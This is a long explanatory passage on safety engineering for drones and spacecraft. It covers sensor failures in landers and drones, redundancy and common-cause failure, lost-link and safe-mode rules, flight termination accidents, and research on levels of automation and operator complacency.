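If the source described the rule correctly, the MK27's logic would probably have rejected this error. At 66 m neither prong would have been pressed in, so the vote would have been two to one against a landing. The MK27 was not necessarily the safer aircraft, since switches can stick or break, as Thales found with Watchkeeper's forerunner, but Amazon seems to have removed a useful check without fully replacing it. The company has since changed the drone's altitude sensing, and the Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in March 2025. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause a crash, but it has declined to explain how.

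### Two landers that lost track of their altitude

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli was descending to Mars under its parachute. ESA's inquiry found that the lander had rotated faster than expected when the parachute opened. For about a second, its inertial measurement unit (IMU) gave the highest reading it could. The software treated that reading as the true rate of rotation and kept adding it up, which made its attitude estimate wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander as almost upside down.

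The radar then measured the distance to the ground. A radar beam usually points at a slant, so software has to convert the distance into a height. In simplified form, the calculation is:

**height = distance × cos(tilt)**

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km gives a height of about −3.6 km, far below the surface. The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for the ground. It fell from about 3.7 km and hit Mars at an estimated 540 km per hour. A plausibility check could have caught the impossible altitude, but the software would still have needed another way to work out which way was up.

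The first lander from the Japanese company ispace had the opposite problem in April 2023, when its software rejected a correct altitude reading. According to ispace's analysis, the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander flew over the rim of a crater on the Moon, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The software was designed to reject readings that differed too much from its estimated altitude, so it classed the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

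When its altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. It was upright and moving at less than 1 m per second, as planned, and it kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. The company had changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

In both landers, the altitude sensor was right and the estimate was wrong, while with Watchkeeper the lasers were wrong. A gate that compares one sensor with one prediction can't distinguish these cases. The pattern of readings over time can help, because random faults tend to produce scattered readings, while a sensor that correctly measures the drop at a cliff will keep giving consistent ones. Software can therefore reconsider its estimate after rejecting a run of consistent readings. Cloud can also produce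 consistent readings for a while, so a second source of altitude is still valuable.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose each of two sensors falsely indicates a touchdown once in 1,000 landings, and the software cuts the engines only if both agree. If the errors are independent, so that an error in one sensor makes an error in the other no more likely, the chance that both err is:

**1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000**

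Now suppose half of each sensor's errors come from rain that affects both at once. Rain then causes a joint error in one landing out of 2,000. The remaining errors coincide only once in 4 million landings, so they add almost nothing to the risk. The second sensor therefore halves the risk, but it would cut it by a factor of 1,000 if all the errors were independent. Even a small shared cause would still remove most of that benefit.

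| Share of each sensor's errors due to a shared cause | Joint errors per million landings |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |
| All | 1,000 |

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and Watchkeeper's lasers are a nearly pure example. On all three of WK006's approaches, both lasers measured less than 1 m when the drone was over 300 ft up. If each of those six readings had been an independent one-in-1,000 error, the chance of all six would have been one in a billion billion. Cloud caused all six. A separate safety monitor connected to the same lasers would have received the same false height.

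The difference matters more as fleets grow. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. If each delivery ended in one landing, one joint error per million landings would mean 500 false touchdowns a year. With the invented numbers above and a 10% shared cause, there would be about 50,000.

A backup sensor should therefore fail for different reasons from the main one, but it doesn't have to be as accurate. A barometer may be unable to distinguish a height of 3 m from zero, but it can easily distinguish 100 m from zero, and mistaking one of those for the other destroyed WK006. Even two very different sensors may still give the same wrong answer if the same faulty software function processes both readings.

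### Three good navigators and one bad one

Even when sensors don't fail together, software needs a sound rule for choosing between them. On 21 June 2017 a $79 million Global Hawk drone broke up over California while three of its four navigators, the units that report its position, attitude and motion, were working normally. The pilot had switched off two of the four after take-off, following standard procedure, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released*.

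About 49 minutes into the flight, one of the two remaining navigators, LNA, began to indicate falsely that the left wing was low. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft rolled right three seconds later to correct the nonexistent tilt. By 5.5 seconds it had rolled about 152 degrees and was almost upside down. It dived with its engine at full throttle. After 17 seconds it regained control of its roll, but it was still gaining speed, and its structure probably failed after about 34 seconds. The remote crew had almost no time to intervene. Tests on the recovered navigator did not reveal why it had produced the false data.

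The flight computer ranked the navigators in a fixed order: KNA, KNB, LNA, LNB. If all of them appeared equally good, it followed the highest-ranked one that was switched on, which was LNA because KNA and KNB were off. The computer was designed to detect bad data, but it missed LNA's error. The board's timeline records that the system confirmed one navigation component as an outlier 3.1 seconds after the error began, but does not identify the component. The board concluded that the system never detected the false data, so the system may have rejected a healthy component.

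The board found that switching off KNA and KNB contributed substantially to the loss, because the aircraft would otherwise have been following KNA, which was giving accurate data. That is true of this flight, but if KNA had been the faulty unit and the computer had missed its error in the same way, the aircraft would have followed KNA even with three good navigators running. Keeping more navigators on helps reliably only if the computer checks them against one another.

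Software often handles disagreement between navigation units by taking the middle value. Suppose three units report rolls of 0, 1 and −60 degrees. Their average is about −20 degrees, so an aircraft in level flight that used the average would roll to correct a bank it didn't have. The middle value is 0, so the bad reading has no effect. With only two readings, 0 and −60, the software can detect an error but needs other evidence to identify which unit is wrong. For example, an aircraft banked at 60 degrees normally turns quickly, so if satellite navigation shows a straight track, the −60 reading is probably wrong. Taking the middle value also fails if two of the three units share an error, because the middle value is then wrong too.

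When sensors disagree about whether a vehicle has touched down, the rule for what to do can depend on which mistake is worse. A drone that keeps its propellers running on the ground wastes charge and could injure somebody who approaches it, but one that stops them at 60 m will crash. It therefore makes sense to keep them running while the sensors disagree and to alert the operator. The software also needs a plan for a disagreement that lasts too long, because the vehicle cannot wait indefinitely. The ispace lander, for example, ran out of fuel while it was still descending gently under power.

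## Faults and lost contact

When a fault persists or a vehicle loses radio contact, it follows rules that people wrote before the mission. For a spacecraft, the last resort is usually to stop its activities and wait, because a probe in open space can drift for days without harm. A drone can't wait for long, so its rules have to get it safely to the ground.

### From a bad reading to safe mode

Suppose a probe is cruising between planets when its gyroscope starts to indicate a turn of 2 degrees per second. The probe isn't turning. If the control software acted on the reading, it would fire the thrusters to stop the turn and set the probe spinning the other way. Details vary between spacecraft, but fault protection typically works through four steps:

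1. Detect the fault. A monitor compares the gyroscope with the star camera, which shows no turn. It responds only after ten conflicting readings in a row, so a single stray reading has no effect.
2. Isolate it. The thrusters haven't fired, so nothing could have started such a turn. The software attributes the fault to the gyroscope and stops using its readings.
3. Switch to a backup. The software powers up a spare gyroscope and checks it against the star camera. If the spare is wrong too, the fault may lie in something they share, such as a power supply or the computer that reads them, and the software can switch to a spare for that.
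4. Enter safe mode if no spare helps, or if the probe is losing power in the meantime. The software cancels the command sequence, turns off the instruments, points the solar panels at the Sun and waits for commands from Earth.

The number of readings in the first step is a compromise. If the monitor reacts to one reading, it will swap out healthy equipment and leave the probe on its last spare until people can correct the mistake. If it waits for a hundred, the thrusters have longer to push the probe the wrong way.

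A spacecraft can enter safe mode even when nothing has failed. On 3 September 2026 BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury, released the module that had carried it there. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026) reports that the rest of the spacecraft then entered safe mode, and counts the operation as a success. Controllers waited nearly two hours for confirmation from 200 million km away. A radio signal covers that distance in 11 minutes, so most of the wait was presumably because the spacecraft had to steady itself and point an antenna before it could send confirmation.

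### When stopping would lose the mission

A spacecraft cannot stop and wait during a landing. Schiaparelli was 3.7 km above Mars when it released its parachute, and turning off its instruments at that point would not have helped. Entering orbit poses a similar problem, because the spacecraft must fire its engine near the planet to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to hold it. If the engine stops early and stays off, the spacecraft may fly past and never get another chance.

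Engineers often suspend safe mode for manoeuvres that cannot wait for help from Earth, such as Cassini's entry into orbit around Saturn in 2004. The engine had to fire for about 96 minutes, and a radio signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the engine had stopped in the first minute, a restart command from Earth would have arrived about 168 minutes later, more than an hour after the burn should have ended. Cassini therefore carried a second main engine, and its software could switch to it without instructions from Earth.

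Suspending safe mode leaves the rest of fault protection running. The software can still switch to a spare part, provided the manoeuvre continues. It drops responses that would abandon the plan, and may let a component overheat if it will probably last until the end of the burn. Suppose that carrying on with a suspected fault saves the spacecraft six times out of ten. While the spacecraft is entering orbit, stopping might never save the mission, so carrying on is better. In cruise, stopping nearly always saves the mission, with the loss of perhaps a week of observations, so the same fault should lead to safe mode.

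According to ESA's *Latest updates*, when BepiColombo arrived in November 2026, an issue during the thruster burn ended the manoeuvre early, and controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode when its signal returned after a scheduled loss of contact. It had still entered orbit, using "weak stability capture", in which a spacecraft arrives more slowly than is typical for a planetary mission. Only some spacecraft travelling to the Moon had used this method before.

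A spacecraft that arrives more slowly has less speed to lose, so a shortened burn need not make it miss the planet. ESA's *Training while flying* also describes 16 planned burns for BepiColombo, so the mission did not depend on one long burn as Cassini's did. HotHardware's *After 8 Years In Transit, BepiColombo Reaches Mercury For Epic Close-Up* gives safety as the reason for choosing this method, and that reason looks sound after the events of November. By early December the mission was on track to release its two science orbiters on 9–10 December. Mission designers can sometimes choose a route on which the mission can survive an interrupted burn, so that protecting the spacecraft doesn't mean giving up the manoeuvre.

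### The lost-link sequence

A ground station typically sends a drone a short "heartbeat" message about once a second. When several in a row fail to arrive, the drone's software treats the link as lost. The warehouse crew's rule, which sends the drone home after 30 seconds, might run as follows:

1. Timeout: for the first 5 seconds without a heartbeat, the drone carries on with its survey.
2. Hold: it hovers for the next 25 seconds, because many interruptions end by themselves. A fixed-wing drone circles instead.
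3. Climb: it rises from 30 m to 50 m to clear obstacles on the way home. The extra height may also restore the link, since fewer buildings then block the signal.
4. Return or land: it flies to the home position that it recorded at take-off and lands there. If it lacks the charge, or can no longer work out its position, it lands somewhere nearer.

Somebody has to choose each of these numbers. A one-second timeout might make the drone break off its survey every time it passed behind a chimney, while a one-minute timeout would let it fly much further out of contact before responding. A climb to 50 m is too low if the repair crane is 60 m high. The home position can also be out of date, for example if the crew launched the drone from a boat that has since moved.

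The last step, landing, requires the hardest judgement. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, point out that the safest landing site is not always the closest. The aircraft has to find possible sites, compare the risk to people at each and reach the one it selects, perhaps with a damaged motor. A simple drone just descends wherever it is, which is acceptable over a field but not over a motorway. An armed drone also needs a rule about whether it may still attack without a link.

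### Enough charge to get home

The return works only if the drone starts it with enough charge. Suppose a drone with a 200 Wh battery is 6 km from home. It flies at 15 m per second through the air and uses 500 W. Landing takes 10 Wh, and the crew want 40 Wh in reserve. The charge at which it must turn back is:

**charge needed = power × distance ÷ (airspeed − headwind) + landing + reserve**

In a headwind of 5 m per second, the drone covers 10 m of ground each second, so the flight takes 600 seconds. At 500 W that uses 83 Wh. With 10 Wh for landing and 40 Wh for the reserve, the total is about 133 Wh, or two thirds of a full battery. In still air the flight takes 400 seconds and uses 56 Wh, which brings the total down to about 106 Wh.

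The last column of the table shows how much energy would be left after landing if the crew had instead told the drone to turn back at 50% charge (100 Wh).

| Wind on the way home | Flight time | Charge needed to turn back | Left after turning back at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s tailwind | 300 s | 92 Wh (46%) | 48 Wh |
| None | 400 s | 106 Wh (53%) | 34 Wh |
| 5 m/s headwind | 600 s | 133 Wh (67%) | 7 Wh |
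| 10 m/s headwind | 1,200 s | 217 Wh (108%) | Battery empty 2.4 km from home |

The 50% rule fails in still air and in the 5 m/s headwind, because both flights use part of the reserve. In still air the drone uses only 6 Wh of it. In the 5 m/s headwind it lands with 7 Wh left, enough for about 48 more seconds at cruising power, which gives it little time to wait if the landing pad is blocked. In the 10 m/s headwind even a full battery is not enough for the return, so the drone should not have flown that far.

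The 50% rule is too cautious close to home. At a distance of 1 km in still air, the drone needs only 59 Wh when it turns back, so the rule would end its work with 41 Wh to spare, enough for almost five more minutes of flying. Raising the percentage would make long flights safer but leave even more energy unused on short ones, so the software needs to recalculate the threshold as the drone moves.

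In wind, a crew that watches only the battery gauge can also overestimate how long the drone can work. The wind that slows the drone on the way home speeds it up on the way out, so it covers the outward 6 km in five minutes and arrives with about 79% charge, ignoring the energy for take-off. Even with that much charge, it can work for only three minutes before it has to turn back at 67%.

A lost link makes the calculation harder. Hovering for 25 seconds uses another 3.5 Wh, so a drone already at its threshold should skip the hold. Climbing to the return height may also take the drone into stronger wind. If the headwind there is 8 m per second instead of 5, the drone needs 169 Wh, and one that turned back at 133 Wh would land with about 4 Wh. Someone has to decide in advance that the battery rule overrides the waiting rule, because nobody can intervene when both apply.

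### Two drones that did not come home

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 1,430 kg, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said the helicopter should then have returned to the airfield immediately. Instead, it flew about 37 km in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Another spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, said it was about 40 miles (64 km) from the city.

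The operator regained control by moving to another ground control station, which suggests the helicopter's radio was working and the original break may have been on the ground. The Navy found a "software anomaly" that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted flights and developed a correction, but the news accounts don't explain what the anomaly was. Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but those hours are weak evidence that the lost-link rule works, because the rule runs only when contact fails.

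On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched a Shadow, a 200 kg Army reconnaissance drone, from a catapult and lost contact with it almost immediately. After a search, the Army concluded that it had probably disintegrated nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree west of Denver, Colorado, with a wing missing. It had flown about 630 miles (1,010 km), according to *Unanswered questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* (Horton, 2017) in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes.

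The 77-mile range that the newspaper gives for the Shadow is the reach of the ground station's radio. It doesn't limit how far the aircraft can fly, and the aircraft can stay up for about nine hours. Radar data show it about 400 miles into its flight after five hours and ten minutes. At the same average speed, it would have covered the full distance in a little over eight hours, so it could have flown until its fuel was nearly gone.

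It is less clear why the drone didn't return, since the Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point after a lost link. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on unmanned systems policy, thought that the emergency programming might have failed and that the drone "just kept flying" on its last heading. The radar track only partly fits this explanation, because the drone first flew east but turned sharply north after crossing into New Mexico, long after the link was lost. The Army was still investigating in March 2017 and had not given a cause.

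A drone may start its emergency plan as intended, but the plan itself may be faulty. In an accident report on an MQ-1B Predator, US Air Force investigators describe a memory problem that disrupted the flight computer's code while the aircraft was automatically receiving a new emergency mission. The faulty code probably corrupted that mission. When the link failed, the drone flew towards a wrong waypoint at a wrong altitude and gradually descended into the ground. Software can detect a changed plan with a checksum, a short number that it calculates from the file and compares with a stored value. The aircraft would still need an intact plan to use instead, preferably one in a separate memory.

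### A stop command from another test range

Test ranges use flight termination systems to bring down unmanned aircraft that might otherwise hit people. One of these systems caused the Global Hawk crash of 29 March 1999, when the aircraft responded as designed to a test transmission by a team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. TIME's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how the aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data, rolled onto its back at 400 miles an hour and dived, surprising the pilot of an F-16 flying alongside. It released its fuel from the wingtips and crashed in restricted airspace without a fire, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999). Nobody was hurt, but the program lost the aircraft and its only complete set of sensors.

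The signal came from more than 250 km away, as the aviation journalist Norris reported. It reached the Global Hawk because the aircraft was at 41,000 ft (12.5 km), the altitude in Aviation Week's *Global Hawk crash*. Ignoring mountains and the bending of radio waves, the distance to the horizon is:

**horizon in km = 3.57 × √(height in m)**

The horizon is about 400 km away at 12,500 m but only 113 km away at 1,000 m, so a lower aircraft in the same place would probably have been out of reach. The Air Force's procedures suited lower aircraft. FlightGlobal (2000) explains that frequency coordination was compulsory only within one training area, and that Edwards, where the Global Hawk was based, was in a different area from Nellis.

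Chance also played a part. The flight repeated one that the crew had abandoned three days earlier, and Drezner and Leonard found that the person who usually coordinated frequencies at Edwards was on leave on the day of the repeat flight. They also report that the accident report said the contractor had not followed the notification procedure for the new date, while some participants said it had told the right office.

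None of this would have mattered if the aircraft had been able to reject the command. NASA slides on termination systems describe the two types common at the time. One responded to three tones in a simple order, and the other to a tone pattern eleven characters long. Neither used encrypted commands. These receivers check that the pattern is right, but not who sent it or which aircraft it was for.

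Command authentication adds that check. The sender and the aircraft share a secret key, and the sender attaches a tag to each command:

**tag = f(key, command, aircraft's identity, message number)**

The function f mixes these values so thoroughly that nobody without the key can work out the right tag. The aircraft calculates the tag itself and carries out the command only if the two match. The message number increases each time, so an opponent who records a valid command can't reuse it later.

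How people distribute the keys matters as much as the function, and each aircraft or each flight needs its own key. The Nellis team was an authorised Air Force team testing the right code for that type of aircraft, in preparation for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month. If every Global Hawk had shared one key and one identity, the command would have passed the check and the aircraft would still have crashed.

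The accident helped start a program to encrypt termination commands, according to NASA's *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* page, which also cites the loss of STARS, an Army missile. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) reports that an accidental destruct action ended that missile's flight about 55 seconds after launch. Encryption and authentication stop outsiders from sending the command, but they can't stop an authorised person from sending it by mistake.

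A remote stop control can itself cause losses, because a false command can destroy a healthy aircraft. Suppose that in 10,000 flights the system brings down one aircraft heading for a town, but false commands destroy five healthy ones. Those losses may be acceptable over an empty range if the system protects a town. They would be harder to justify for delivery drones over a city, where the falling aircraft is itself the danger.

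Designers of flight termination systems usually separate arming from firing, so that one stray signal can't set off the system. The Global Hawk received both commands from Nellis, so the separation didn't protect it. A NASA (2023) bulletin on crewed rockets recommends arming the system only when firing is imminent, and designing it so that even two faults together can't set it off. Commercial termination units lack such controls because their makers designed them for uncrewed vehicles, to protect the public and ground crews.

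Some systems end the flight when a signal disappears, rather than when a command arrives. They can still end it if the command link breaks, but a jammer or a failed transmitter could also bring down the aircraft. A stop command does the least harm when another system can take over, as the ordinary flight software could on Deep Space 1 after a command to disable Remote Agent.

### Many drones with the same rule

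On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing over Cockle Bay at the Vivid Sydney festival when many began to leave their formation. The operator, Skymagic, lost 89 of them. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 ended up in the water and six on a boardwalk, while the main fleet landed safely. Nobody was injured. A festival spokesperson said that, to their knowledge, no drone had landed outside the exclusion zone, which presumably included the boardwalk.

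Skymagic said in SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* that the radio environment changed unexpectedly after take-off and made the drones' positions less accurate. Some began emergency landings. Others reached the geofence, shut down as their rules required and fell into the water. The company had not seen the problem in tests, rehearsals or pre-flight checks, and it told DroneXL (2026) that the interference was not deliberate. So far this is the operator's own account. Australia's transport accident investigator listed its inquiry as active and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year (ATSB, 2026).

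If the account is right, the drones followed their rules. Each rule makes sense for a single aircraft. A drone with a poor position estimate should land, and one that has reached the edge of a closed area should fall into the water before it can reach the crowd. Skymagic said the system had "reacted appropriately and safely", which was true for the spectators.

The rules are less suited to a fleet. Suppose each drone needs an emergency landing once in 1,000 shows, independently of the others. A fleet of 1,000 then averages one emergency landing per show, and the drone has plenty of room to come down. But a change in the radio environment can affect many drones at once, as the cloud at Boscombe Down affected both of Watchkeeper's lasers, and the landings then interfere with one another. If one drone starts descending at 2 m per second while another is hovering 3 m directly below it, they collide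 in 1.5 seconds.

A fleet could have its own rule, such as landing in layers from the bottom up once 5% of the drones report poor positions. But the drones would need a radio link to coordinate the landing, and the radio may have failed. Storing a timed landing slot on each drone before take-off would avoid that problem, though every drone would still have to detect that the landing had begun. A false alarm would also do more harm under a fleet rule, because it would land every drone instead of just one.

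In an earlier accident, in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour and soon saw that several were out of position, both by watching the sky and from errors on the control screen. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* reports that the fleet still moved automatically towards the show area, and more errors followed. A simpler first safeguard would be for the software to check the whole fleet's positions before starting that move. This could have kept the drones near the launch site while the pilot decided whether to land them.

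## How people and vehicles share decisions

While the radio link works, a crew can approve every move the vehicle makes, step in only when they object, or hand over a whole task. Their choice affects their workload, how many vehicles they can run and how likely they are to notice a mistake.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out its ten levels. The table paraphrases the version in common use since 2000 and applies it to the warehouse drone, which has spotted a dark patch on the roof.

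| Level | What the computer does | The drone and the dark patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The pilot sees the patch on video and flies to it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Lists every position for a close-up |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Offers three positions |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests 10 m up, on the south side |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Goes there after the pilot presses "yes" |
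| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Goes there in 10 seconds unless the pilot presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Takes the close-up and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Takes it and records it in the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | Reports it only if the picture shows a hole |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Takes it whatever the pilot commands |

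The scale mainly describes how a person and a computer choose an action, which is only part of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each function can have its own level. The warehouse inspection might look like this, with approximate levels:

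| Function | Arrangement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | The drone photographs the roof every 8 m and sends all the pictures to the ground station | 7 |
| Analyse | Software searches the pictures for damage and displays only those it flags | 9 |
| Decide | Software proposes a close-up, and the pilot approves or refuses | 5 |
| Act | The drone flies to the position by itself and reports when it arrives | 7 |

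The software analyses the pictures at level 9, though the crew would probably call this a level 5 drone because the pilot approves every close-up. If the software misses a hole, it doesn't propose a close-up for the pilot to approve. The crew could fix this by looking through all 17 pictures themselves, which would take a minute or two.

### What a single level hides

Critics object that a level describes how people and vehicles divide the work but leaves out how they depend on each other. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises several versions of this objection. Naikar argues that levels record who does a task but not who could do it. Two drones may both be at level 5, for example, but only one may have a pilot who can fly it home by hand if the position software fails. Johnson and colleagues would start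 the design from these dependencies and then decide what to automate.

Some industries tried levels of automation and gave them up. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had first defined rigid levels for their pilots. The airlines dropped them because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes, though PetroWiki, the drilling engineers' encyclopedia, still offers the four functions as a first way to sort tasks.

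Researchers who still use levels of automation mostly accept that one number is not enough to describe a system. Endsley treats the level as one variable in a larger model that also covers the interface and the operator's awareness. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a combined measure called the degree of automation, which rises when a computer takes over later functions, such as deciding, or operates at a higher level within a function. Wickens claims that this measure predicts how people will perform, so it can help designers even though it leaves out detail.

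The levels are useful for describing a single decision. "Level 6", for example, means precisely that the pilot has a limited time to object. The levels are poor at describing a whole vehicle, as the warehouse example shows. Whether they predict performance has to be tested by experiment.

### Consent, veto and plays

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the vehicle does if the person doesn't answer. At level 5 it needs the person's consent, so it waits. At level 6 the person has only a veto, so the vehicle acts once the time to object runs out. MITRE, a US research organisation, makes the same distinction between a mode in which the human must concur and one in which the human can only veto.

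The choice between consent and veto should depend on whether it is worse for the drone to act wrongly or to wait too long. The drone should wait for the pilot's consent before descending over a car park where people may be walking. If its battery is low, waiting could destroy it, so it makes more sense for the drone to head home unless the pilot vetoes the move. On a bad link, the drone may start its ten-second veto countdown before its question reaches the pilot, and then count a pilot who never saw the question as having agreed. The countdown should start only when the ground station confirms that the question is on the screen, and the drone needs a separate rule for when no confirmation comes.

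Requiring a pilot's consent to each proposal takes time. If an inspection produces 24 proposals and the pilot needs 10 seconds to judge each, the pilot spends four minutes on them. A drone that hovers at 500 W during that time uses 33 Wh, a sixth of a 200 Wh battery. Letting the drone proceed unless the pilot vetoes a proposal within ten seconds doesn't save any of that charge if the drone hovers through the countdown. It saves the pilot time only on proposals that the pilot doesn't examine.

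Miller and Parasuraman proposed a different arrangement, modelled on a sports team, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). The captain calls a play by name, and the players, who have practised it, work out the details as it unfolds. A drone crew might have a play called "inspect roof", which covers the flight out, the two passes, close-ups of any damage and the return. By calling it, the pilot makes one large decision in advance instead of 24 small ones during the flight. The pilot can also add a limit, such as "stay north of the ridge", or specify one step exactly and leave the rest to the planner.

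Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested an early delegation interface in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005). Participants controlled up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual waypoints or both. They did best when they could switch between the two, though their workload rose slightly. In a further experiment, flexible interfaces beat restricted ones with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. Participants with eight robots may have had no time to decide how much to delegate.

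A play also depends on its name covering the same tasks for the pilot and the software. If the pilot assumes that "inspect roof" includes the gutters but the software's task network doesn't include them, the drone will skip the gutters and report success.

### When people stop checking

Consent and veto both depend on the person actually checking. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants track a target and manage fuel by hand while also catching any engine faults that an automated monitor missed. Participants caught about 33% of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. People who had only the engine display to watch caught nearly all of them, so the faults were easy enough to see. The constant-reliability group had stopped looking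 because they were busy and the automation seemed predictable.

That result is relevant to newer systems too. In the 2026 underwater-vehicle tests by Ellis and colleagues, the operator had nothing to correct when the best model carried out a four-step plan. An operator who approves a hundred such plans without finding an error is in a position much like that of the participants with steady automation.

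Leaving a person one real task may help them stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots made the largest tracking errors under manual control, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The faster responses suggest that the pilots were more alert, but don't establish that they made better decisions about the weapon.

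The broadest evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

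Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it applies to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The table shows what happened in each as automation increased. A dash marks a missing figure.

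| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after automation failed | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their expertise | Worse | – | No effect |
| Active-duty military, futuristic task | No effect | – | No effect |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better | – | – |
| Nuclear operators | No effect | – | Better |

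The pattern certainly differs from the one the meta-analysis found. But only the air traffic controllers' row has a figure for what happened after a failure, and the drop in performance after a failure is the part of the lumberjack effect that matters most for safety. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). We can't conclude from one experiment with controllers that professionals are immune, or predict how badly a drone crew would do from experiments mostly on students.

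Later work has not resolved this trade-off. Johnson (2025), writing on industrial work, still describes it as clear and cites the 2014 meta-analysis. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* calls it a conundrum, because as automation becomes more reliable, operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. Kaber describes a similar problem for drivers. Automation takes over the common, easy hazards first, so drivers lose practice, and their skill at handling moderate hazards may fade faster than engineers can automate that work. A drone pilot who takes over only in strong gusts would likewise get no practice in calmer conditions.

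According to a U.S. Air Force report on autonomy, decision aids can slow operators' decisions, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. Adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and computer as conditions change, looks more promising. A review for the NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, found that it generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also seemed to help them recognise failures, but research on this is limited.

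### How many vehicles one person can run

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds before it needs a person, who then spends 30 seconds on it. During those 120 seconds the operator can attend to four other drones, at 30 seconds each, before returning to the first. The general formula is:

**number of vehicles = time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ attention time + 1**

Here the formula gives 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), call this number fan-out. It is an upper limit, reached only if the drones need help strictly in turn and the operator never pauses.

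In practice, two drones will sometimes need help at the same time. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives the following results:

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before a drone gets attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 6 s |
| 3 | 55% | 14 s |
| 4 | 69% | 24 s |
| 5 | 80% | 37 s |

With five drones, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet a drone that needs help waits 37 seconds on average. A drone flying at 15 m per second would travel 555 m in that time, so it needs a safe way to wait.

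The operator also loses time working out what each drone has been doing. When Cummings and Mitchell included such delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), their estimates of how many aircraft one person could control fell by up to 67%. Loss of awareness was the largest cause. Even for a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. If the operator in the example needs 20 seconds to catch up before each 30-second task, the formula gives 120 ÷ 50 + 1, or 3.4, so the operator can run three drones.

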